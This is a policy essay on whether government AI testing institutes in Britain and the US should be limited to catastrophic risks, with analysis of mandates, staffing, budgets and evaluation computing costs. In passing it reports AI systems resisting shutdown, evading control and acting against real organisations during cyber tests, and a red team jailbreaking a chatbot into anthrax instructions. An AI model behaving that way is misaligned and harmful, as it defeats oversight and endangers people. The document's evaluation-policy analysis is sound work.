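# The Case for Limiting Government AI Institutes to Catastrophic Risks

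## What a catastrophe-only mandate covers and how the case for it runs

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and reports what it finds to ministers, officials and sometimes the public. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Australia has one too, and in May 2026 Britain agreed to share findings with it, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

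Government AI institutes are small, and people disagree about how much they should take on. A catastrophe-only mandate would limit an institute to chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy risks from advanced AI. A broad mandate would also cover harms such as bias, misinformation, job loss and emotional dependence on chatbots. Supporters of the narrower mandate argue that a small institute can do a few hard things well, but would do its work badly if it took on many. They need not think the other harms are trivial.

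### What the institutes do

Both bodies have changed their names. On 2 November 2023 the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the Frontier AI Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, with Ian Hogarth staying on as chair. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Both names are abbreviated AISI.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. By 12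 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order changed federal terminology but not the scope of existing law, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains. Below, "CAISI" refers to the institute under either of its last two names.

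Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British body's founding paper, says that the institute is "not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions, and does not aim to label any system safe. Nobody in the US federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, the American institute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). When the administration blocked Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, the Commerce Department formally made the decision after a struggle among people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of the models days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence.

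What an institute does have is its findings. It can brief ministers, publish a report, or tell a developer privately about a weakness and hope for a fix. Even publication depends on political leave. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and in the autumn AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still described a body that had stopped publishing its research. (The stop may not have been total: NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in the middle of that June.)

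An institute that cannot give orders depends mostly on the quality of its findings for influence, so the dispute over mandates is largely about depth. Depth means how far an institute's findings in one domain go beyond what the developer or a generalist could produce, and how much decision-makers can rely on them.

### The four risks and how an institute tests for them

Chemical risk is the oldest of the four in the policy literature. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an advocacy group, recounts an exercise in which a Swiss government laboratory asked a computational toxicology company to look for dual uses of AI in drug discovery. The worry is that software that learns to screen out poisonous compounds also learns what makes them poisonous. On biological risk, evaluators could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, might help a novice produce a bioweapon, and Anthropic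 added safeguards.

Cyber risk includes a model finding an unknown flaw in a water company's software and writing the code to exploit it. Autonomy risk, also called loss of control, is the risk that an AI system acts harmfully on its own, outside what its operators authorised. One example is a system that resists an attempt to shut it down. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) counted this among behaviours that AI had already shown.

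An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question, a tester may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Elicitation means using tools, prompts and long runs to draw out a model's full ability, so that a test does not understate it. The founding paper had already listed this problem for research, as an "evaluation-capability gap". One remedy is to remove the refusals before testing. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or absent safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

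A model's danger depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. A high score alone does not show danger, because the same information may be available in any university library. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a hazardous laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and 25 of 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 25 had completed it without the model, the uplift would be zero. A 2024 Senate bill used the same comparison. Officials would first have set a "baseline risk", a person's ability to create a threat without access to an advanced model, and then assessed whether the model raised it.

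Measuring uplift takes people who know the science, and it is most useful before a model's public release. Testing at that stage requires the developer's permission, known as pre-deployment access. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and NIST named Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as the newest signatories. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, a taskforce CAISI convenes on national security testing.

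None of this is compulsory. An executive order of June 2026 added a second, classified channel for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and participating developers are then asked for up to 30 days' early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes this channel as voluntary too.

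### The wording of the mandates

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, set the British institute's remit in a written statement on 24 February 2025, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. He wrote that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". Near the end, he raised autonomy by citing a warning that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them.

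The British remit is therefore wider than a catastrophe-only mandate, because it includes fraud, a serious crime that involves large sums but is ordinary police business and not a catastrophe in the sense used here. The exclusion is also loose, since "doesn't centre on" only describes an emphasis. It rests on a ministerial statement, which isn't binding in the way a statute is, so a later minister could widen the remit again with another statement.

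Kyle presented the mandate as unchanged, but the founding paper of 2023 listed "societal impacts" among its four priorities for early evaluations. That heading covered psychological harm, privacy, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination. The paper also included large-scale disinformation under misuse. The staff may have spent most of their time on security from the beginning, but Britain started with a broad formal mandate and later narrowed it.

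The American wording dates from June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI six tasks. One is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same list with "SI" in place of "AI".

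The centre's list of risks omits autonomy. The words "such as" allow for risks that aren't named, but "demonstrable" may be meant to limit which ones, since loss of control was the least demonstrated of the four risks in 2025. The closest match elsewhere in the centre's six tasks is a duty to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversary countries, which is more a worry about foreign governments than about machines. NIST has since announced a document on incident readiness in the training and evaluation of AI. Judging by its title, the subject is closer to autonomy than to chemistry or biology, so the centre's work may already extend beyond its list.

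CAISI's remaining tasks have little to do with catastrophe. It is to help industry write voluntary standards, assess how far foreign AI systems have spread and the state of international competition, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its mandate therefore covers a narrow set of harms but a fairly broad range of other work. Because neither the British nor the American institute is strictly catastrophe-only, their records provide only a rough test of the case for a narrow mandate.

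A strict limit appears only in a bill that never became law, the US Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Introduced on 19 December 2024, it would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to oversee chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would have had to run a prescribed evaluation before release and submit the results, but the head of the office could not have required them to test for any other kind of risk. The bill's list also omits autonomy, which could have been covered only in a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" due every two years. Within its narrow field, the office would have had a power that neither existing institute holds. After a review of up to 90 days, it could have prohibited a model's deployment, with violations punishable by fines of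 up to a million dollars a day and up to ten years in prison.

### Who argues for a narrow remit

Kyle, the most senior advocate, gave his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", that capabilities relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expects of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias. Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported him in the UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, saying, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security."

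The fullest proposal in the United States is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a policy fellow who wants to expand CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+". The new centre would have "a clear mandate focused on large-scale AI risks" and would evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, potential weaponisation, deception and power-seeking. This mandate is closer to catastrophe-only than either government's text, because it includes autonomy and gives the centre no duties on ordinary crime.

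The senators behind the 2024 bill had set out their approach that April. Senator Jack Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described it as the first congressional framework "to deal exclusively with the extreme risks" of future models. Senator Maggie Hassan's office used the word "exclusively" again in December, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation declared its support in Chris MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

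The main opponents on record are the Center for AI Policy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Center for AI Policy objected to the British renaming. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI asked the senators to add the control of autonomous systems to their list.

The advocates agree more on the remit than on the reasons for it. Mitt Romney hoped for action "without hampering American innovation", and he and his colleagues kept the list of risks short partly to limit the duties placed on industry. That argument concerns regulation and doesn't address whether an institute tests better when it covers fewer risks. The memo mostly calls for more money and better security. Kyle comes closest to arguing that a narrow focus allows deeper testing, but he asserts the need for focus without explaining what an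 institute would lose with a wider remit.

### The argument in premises

Put together from these pieces, the case for a catastrophe-only mandate runs as follows.

1. The specialists and the computing power that good evaluations need are scarce.
2. Unrelated tasks draw on the same people and machines, so each one added makes the work on catastrophic risks shallower.
3. Security agencies and AI developers cooperate more with a narrow body than with a broad one.
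4. Other bodies can take on the harms that the institute leaves out.

Therefore an institute limited to catastrophic risks will achieve more depth where depth matters most, at little cost elsewhere.

The case for a narrow remit assumes that skilled staff and computing power are scarce even for a well-funded institute. If an institute with enough money could hire the biologists and rent the processors it wanted within a few months, a larger grant would relieve an overstretched institute without narrowing its remit. The memo on CAISI+ asks for special hiring powers and a dedicated high-security computing facility, on the view that money spent under ordinary government rules would not secure the staff or the computing. The scarcity premise fails if that view is wrong.

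The dilution claim would be false if there were large economies of scope, the savings from using one team, tool or relationship for several tasks. For example, the software that elicits a model's hacking ability might also run a fraud test with small changes, so adding the fraud test would take little extra work. The claim would also be false for tasks that share nothing with the catastrophic-risk work. A psychologist who studies dependence on chatbots would not have designed a virology test anyway, and hiring one uses money that could have paid a virologist but takes none of the virologists' time. The claim is strongest for tasks in between, which need the same scarce engineers without helping with their other work.

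The premise about cooperation covers both security agencies and developers, which have different motives. Security agencies hold secret information, and ministers argued in the founding paper that only governments can run national security evaluations because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. If those agencies care about clearances and secure facilities but not about what else the institute studies, a broad remit does not reduce their cooperation. Developers choose whether to share their unreleased models. The premise fails for them if they have given a broad institute the same access as a narrow one, or if they grant and withhold access for commercial or political reasons unrelated to an institute's remit.

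Both governments can point to other bodies. Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government scheme that supports work on bias and discrimination. NIST runs a separate AI consortium with six task groups, including one on bias and one on chemical and biological security, so the division of labour is not clean even on paper. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* observes that it has been unclear what the consortium has done since its founding in 2024. The premise is still false if such bodies leave the work undone, or if they cannot do it properly without something that only the institute has, above all the unreleased models.

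The four premises are partly independent. Dilution is a problem only if staff are scarce, but better cooperation would favour a narrow body even if staff were plentiful. Someone who doubts that anyone else will address the remaining harms can still support the narrow remit if they think a lower chance of mass death outweighs the work left undone. That is a value judgement, which the institutes' records cannot settle.

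## Specialist staff and the money to hire them

Even a well-funded institute may struggle to hire skilled staff, depending on who can do the testing, what they could earn elsewhere and what the institute can offer them.

### Who does the testing

A biological evaluation needs at least two kinds of expert. A virologist writes tasks that represent real steps towards a dangerous result, and judges whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory. A machine-learning engineer connects the model to tools, gets past its refusals and decides when it has had a fair chance to succeed. Neither can do the other's job, because the engineer may not notice that a fluent protocol leaves out the step where most attempts fail, and the virologist may blame a poor answer on gaps in the model's knowledge when the cause is badly configured software. Chemical evaluations need the same division of work.

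An institute that needs biologists has to hire for particular specialties. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the American centre's chemistry and biology team evaluates tools that predict and design molecules. This is work for a computational or structural biologist. Someone who has spent ten years growing viruses would be better able to judge a chatbot's advice on growing one, but might be little help with protein design.

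Results are easier to check in cyber testing, since an exploit either works or doesn't, but realistic targets are hard to build. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a British test consisting of a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Designing such a network requires an offensive-security engineer, someone paid to break into systems with the owner's permission.

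Testing for autonomy requires expertise in machine learning. The AI Security Institute tests how well models can do their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade control. Its researchers also study whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Many of the people who can build these tests learned how at the companies that make the models, so the institute is bidding against those companies for the same few hundred or few thousand researchers.

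Breaking safeguards takes much the same skills whatever information they block. In May 2026 a British red team, a group that simulates attacks, sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. But Xander Davies, who leads the team, is a computer scientist, and his training would not equip him to judge whether the anthrax instructions would work.

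Experts in both fields are rare because virology takes years to learn and the models that made the combination useful are only a few years old. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade body techUK, calls AI biosecurity "a very specific field" that needs its own specialised talent. NIST narrows the pool further by requiring US citizenship, so it could not hire a young Briton with the same skills as Davies, an American who works in London.

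An institute can rely on other agencies for some of its specialists. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that published a cost estimate for CAISI in 2026, expects the centre to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which already employ the scientists. It also expects the need for engineers to fall after an early peak, since a finished test can be used for years and the engineers who built it can move on to running it. Running a test still takes skill, because besides elicitation, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether the model failed or the question was flawed.

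### What the jobs pay

British staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for CAISI staff, which is the 2025 Washington rate for the top step of GS-15, the highest ordinary federal grade. NIST's actual salaries may differ. To pay senior researchers more, NIST would have to use special scales outside the ordinary grades, as both the Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists recommend.

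AI companies pay far more. The Star reports that many of the British staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. If those packages were worth at least $2 million a year, these people took a pay cut of about nine-tenths. The comparison is rough because such packages often include shares and may cover several years. It also probably fits machine-learning researchers better than virologists, whose other offers come mainly from universities and drug companies.

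Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same complaint to Congress in July 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him as wanting an organisation that can recruit talented people "to come for tours of duty". Some British staff describe their own jobs the same way. An institute that relies on such tours must keep finding replacements, and it loses whatever departing experts knew about its tests.

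Yet in under three years the British institute assembled a technical staff of more than 100, including leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at a fraction of company pay. Hogarth, the chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion, and he called the choice "expensive". The shortage is real, but some specialists will take the pay cut if they think that the work matters and that government is the place to do it.

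### What the two institutes have to spend

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The UK government lists £240 million for it in its parent department's research allocations for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, an average of £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* gives both numbers but doesn't explain the difference, which may come from money outside the research settlement.

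The October 2026 Budget added £120 million. The annual amount is unclear because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for it, although the same release spreads £23 million for the AI Economics Institute "over the next three years". techUK and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* repeat the sum without dates. The money would add £40 million a year if spread over three years, taking the institute's annual budget to about £106 million, and would nearly triple the budget if spent in one year.

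The same Budget may make hiring harder. The Treasury is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million into a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A further £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). All three will need biologists, security engineers or agent researchers, and the new money does not immediately increase the number of these specialists in Britain.

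American funding is much smaller. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports. The amount was the same in each of the two previous years. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brought the 2026 total to roughly $15 million. The loan explains why published comparisons with the British institute differ. The Federation of American Scientists put CAISI's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the funding. At current exchange rates, the British institute's £66 million is about $89 million, nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million.

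Sources also disagree on headcount. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, whereas The Star reports "roughly 100 employees" in all. The institute's own count is probably more accurate, and the newspaper may have counted only technical staff. NIST publishes no total for CAISI and says only that its teams are small. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That would give CAISI at most 33 people if the British total is near 100, though it could have more if the total is well above 100.

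The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing and for work on Chinese models. The main bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

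Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, the amount in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft bill he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan. Accounts differ on why the committee's bill stopped at $20 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources say the amendments were never formally introduced because a House rule bars a bill from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

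None of this had produced money for fiscal year 2027 by the time it began on 1 October. Six weeks later, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026) was still a draft for the committee's own use.

### How many people $15 million buys

The Institute for Progress built its costing from the tasks that the administration had given CAISI. It sorted them into four groups and priced the staff that each would need in a fully equipped centre:

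- bringing AI expertise into government, $3.5 million;
- developing evaluations and standards, $24.6 million;
- monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations, $13.7 million;
- sharing findings, working on international standards and dealing with industry, $10.2 million.

These come to $52 million. Leadership, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million a year. A "limited" version costs $26 million. It would run basic evaluations for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks and look for propaganda and backdoors in Chinese models, but drop many secondary tasks and have much less contact with industry and foreign partners. The 2027 request of $27 million would roughly cover this version.

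The think tank puts the cost of one post at $454,300 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8, because NIST's own accounts show that running its internal operations costs about 1.78 times what it pays in salaries. That gives about $350,000, and another 10% for other overheads brings it to $385,000. The think tank then adds 10% of that figure for contracts and grants ($38,500) and 8% for computing ($30,800).

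Dividing each budget by that figure gives the number of posts it could support. The results below are calculated from the think tank's rates, and neither the think tank nor NIST has published them as staffing plans.

| Annual funding | Posts | Per domain, if three | Per domain, if six |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m (2026 appropriation alone) | 22 | 7 | 3 or 4 |
| $15m (with the loan) | 33 | 11 | 5 or 6 |
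| $20m (Obernolte's bill) | 44 | 14 or 15 | 7 |
| $27m (2027 request) | 59 | 19 or 20 | 9 or 10 |
| $84m ("equipped") | 185 | 61 or 62 | 30 or 31 |

With $15 million, then, CAISI could put 11 people on each of three domains or five or six on each of six. This is the strongest simple argument for a short list. A team of 11 could include several biologists and several engineers. A team of five might have one virologist, and when she left there would be none. (How small a team can get before its work suffers is a separate matter.)

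The example is generous, however, because some of the 33 would be managers and support staff. The think tank allows one manager or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which leaves 28 to 30 people to do testing. The example also uses the same salary for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior scientists.

Other cost figures imply an even smaller team. The Federation of American Scientists proposed 80 to 150 technical staff on $67 million to $155 million a year, or about $840,000 to $1 million each. Britain's £66 million for a little over 100 technical staff is just under $890,000 each. At those rates $15 million supports only 14 to 18 technical staff, which is about five in each of three domains or three in each of six. These figures include more than salaries, such as secure computing in the American proposal and research grants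 in Britain, so they may overstate the cost of adding one scientist. Still, 33 posts is closer to the maximum for $15 million than to a cautious estimate.

### What dropping other work would free

Whether an institute can replace a psychologist with a biologist depends on what stopped it from hiring a biologist before. If it lacked money, the psychologist's salary pays for the biologist. If the government had capped the number of posts, the psychologist's departure frees one. But if the institute already had a budget and a vacancy, and no qualified person would take the job at £145,000, the vacancy stays open and the psychologist's salary goes unspent.

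Britain looks more like the last case. If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the £66 million. Pensions, taxes and any further technical staff would raise that share, and the institute has many other bills, but it is hard to believe that paying a psychologist prevents it from hiring a virologist. A higher pay ceiling, or permission to hire faster, would probably help the biology team more than ending the work on human influence and societal resilience, which the institute still lists among its research areas.

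The exception is staff who could move to work on catastrophic risks. In 2025 the institute published research on how chatbots sway political opinions. If that work occupied engineers who could equally well have built cyber tests, ending it would have freed the people in short supply. But the institute might also have lost useful skills, because measuring uplift means running an experiment on human participants, which social scientists are trained to do.

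Money is much tighter in the United States, where CAISI can now afford only 33 posts, so each hire leaves less for others. But CAISI has little social science to drop. The only team that comes close is Applied Systems, which studies which AI systems users prefer and how far AI raises productivity. CAISI's other duties require more staff. In the fully equipped version, $10.2 million goes on standards, industry relations and sharing findings. If nearly all of that is staff cost, it would fund about 29 posts at $350,000 each, almost as many as CAISI has money for today. A strict catastrophe-only mandate would therefore free posts for scientists mainly by removing CAISI's commercial and diplomatic work. Supporters of a narrow remit seldom mention that work, and the Commerce Department would be reluctant to lose it.

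### Politics and recruitment

Supporters could also argue that a security mission attracts better candidates. Kyle did not claim this in his letter, nor did Hogarth in his statement on the British renaming, and there is little evidence for it. The institute's originally broad mandate did not deter Hogarth, who gave up his Anthropic shares for it. A national-security title might appeal to a former intelligence officer and put off an academic psychologist. It seems less likely to sway a virologist, who would do the same work under either name.

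Political interference has a clearer effect. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. The White House had him removed four days into the job, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked him to resign once the White House realised where he had worked. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder version from the department, which said it had selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding.

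CAISI tests Anthropic's models, so it was reasonable to worry that a head who came from the company might favour it. Britain faced a similar problem with Hogarth, who dealt with it by selling his shares. Removing someone because of a past employer does much more harm to such an institute, because much of its expertise comes from people who have worked at AI companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers could reasonably conclude from the Burns episode that a government post might last less than a week, though nobody has measured how many did.

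Fall then resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*, the administration had lost three AI testing chiefs in about a year. CAISI had a narrow list of risks when Burns and Fall left, and that did not keep either of them. The British institute also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, but he came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and was still in the post in May 2026, eight months after his appointment.

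CAISI also seems to have stopped recruiting. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited software engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists to come forward, and encouraged people who only thought they might fit. By 30 September 2026, CAISI's careers page had "not hiring at this time" under all six teams. NIST gives no reason. The date fits a money shortage, because the last year of the loan ended that day, but it also came a day after the White House order on "Super Intelligence", so NIST may just have been updating the wording of older notices. The notices would also be consistent with a formal freeze, a reorganisation or a full complement of staff.

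An institute that isn't hiring can't add a virologist by cutting its other duties. It can only reassign the staff it already has. Obernolte's bill would help with both funding and recruitment. Its $20 million would pay for about 11 more posts than CAISI's 2026 funding, and Transformer suggests that the stability of a legal footing might attract candidates. It is unclear, though, whether the bill would have kept Burns in his job if it had been law in April.

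## Computing power for testing

Supporters of a narrow remit treat computing power as scarce too, but much of the computing in a government evaluation runs on the machines of the company whose model the institute is testing.

### Which tests need the institute's own machines

When an institute tests a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, the model normally stays on the developer's computers. The institute sends requests over the internet and pays for each token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Long agent runs and repeated attempts at the same task work this way. Attacks on safeguards also go through the developer's interface, because the filters testers want to defeat run on the developer's computers.

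The institute still needs some computers of its own. To test whether an agent can break into a network, the testers build a simulated one on machines they control. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times against two such networks, using virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems. Ordinary servers can run these tests, but containing the agents is harder. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. On 1 October 2026, AISI described security changes to its testing environment and said that work remained.

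Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. It requires specialised processors (GPUs) and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. AISI fine-tuned open protein models to test whether filtering their training data was a good safeguard. The filtering was effective, but fine-tuning could undo its effect.

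Research on a model's internals also requires the weights, since researchers record the model's internal activity as it runs. For an open model, the institute can use its own GPUs, rent some, or share a national supercomputer. For a closed one, it must get the weights from the developer or work on the developer's machines.

### The price of a long test

For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI gave the model ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

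Most of those tokens are repeats, because an agent works in steps and the developer's system processes the history of the run again at each step. Processing a history of 100,000 tokens over 1,000 steps adds up to 100 million tokens, even if the agent wrote only a small part of that total. Developers can store the repeated text (caching) and charge much less for it.

The cost is the number of attempts, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists new input for Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens, so ten attempts using 100 million new input tokens each would cost 10 × 100 × $4, or $4,000. Output costs more, and cached input costs far less. The table shows the cost of a billion tokens of each type for Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable 5.1.

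| If all tokens were | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $200 | $250 |
| New input | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Output | $20,000 | $50,000 |

A real bill would combine tokens charged at different rates. With 95% cached input, 4% new input and 1% output, the ten attempts would cost less than $600 on Opus 5.5. The British institute's spending on other cyber tasks suggests that this is realistic. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Doubling those figures for a limit of 100 million gives $200 for ten average attempts and at most $1,200 for ten expensive ones. The models and tasks were different, so $4,000 is a cautious estimate.

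Testing takes more computing power when each task is repeated, but a few attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to roughly 22% to 40%, but would take ten times as much computing power.

An institute also has to run many different tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses 78 of its narrower cyber tasks, each testing one or a few skills. Running each task five times would take 390 runs and cost $3,900 at the $10 average. With the $4,000 for the long attack, a full round of cyber testing would cost about $8,000 per model.

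Under the Institute for Progress formula, a CAISI with $15 million would have about $1 million a year for computing (33 posts at $30,800 each). That would pay for more than 120 rounds of cyber testing at $8,000 each, but it also has to cover many other expenses, including tests in other domains, servers, fine-tuning, and the trial runs engineers need while building a test. If CAISI did 40 evaluations in one year, about as many as in its whole history up to May 2026, it could still spend $25,000 on each.

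### Searching for something new

Costs rise sharply when testers want to know whether a model can do something nobody has done before. The research group Epoch AI gave several models 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Each model had one attempt per problem and a budget of $300 per attempt, or about $20,000 for the full set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Epoch then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

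The successful attempts made up less than $6,000 of that, based on the costs Epoch AI gives for each solution. Nearly all the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. Testers can't avoid this expense, because they don't know in advance which attempts will work.

An institute would face similar costs to find out whether a model could discover unknown weaknesses in widely used software or encryption. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Mythos Preview to look for cryptographic weaknesses. Ten such searches would use up the $1 million that the formula implies for CAISI. An institute of that size can afford to test many models on known problems but to run only a handful of open-ended searches.

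### British supercomputers and American secure facilities

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a strong position for work on its own or shared machines. It reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource and the national supercomputing programme. The AI Research Resource gives researchers and smaller companies free use of public supercomputers. It combines Isambard-AI in Bristol with Dawn in Cambridge, according to Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI*. The £1.5 billion is the value of computing that the institute shares with many others, and is separate from its own £66 million a year.

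The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) went further and promised the institute a dedicated share of computing power to divide among its projects as it chooses. Ministers also planned to expand the AI Research Resource from 21 AI exaFLOPS (21 quintillion calculations per second) in 2025 to 420 by 2030. But the promise doesn't specify a number of processors or hours, and the institute's account of its resources doesn't include how much of the computing power it uses. Without those figures, nobody outside government can tell whether the institute has too little computing power or more than it needs.

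Demand from other users is high. Sovereign AI, the government's AI investment fund, reports in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it received more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours, or about 7,600 GPUs running non-stop for a year. Start-ups may have asked for more than they expected to get, but without a guaranteed share, an institute could have to queue behind them and miss the short period between receiving a model and its release.

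CAISI doesn't appear to have a comparable public allocation, and other agencies may own the facilities where it does classified testing. The Federation of American Scientists' "CAISI+" memo of mid-2025 suggested using the Department of Energy's classified computers until the centre had its own.

The memo's main request was a small, very secure facility, cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by foreign states. The author cited an estimate that a testing cluster would need 128 to 512 GPUs, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. Less sensitive tests could run on spare capacity at Energy Department laboratories.

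The computing cluster needs to be secure because some tests require the full weights of a model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some tests also use secret data, such as information about the design of nuclear weapons. The author warned that, without a secure enough cluster, the risk of theft would be too high for the centre to host model weights, which would severely limit its evaluations.

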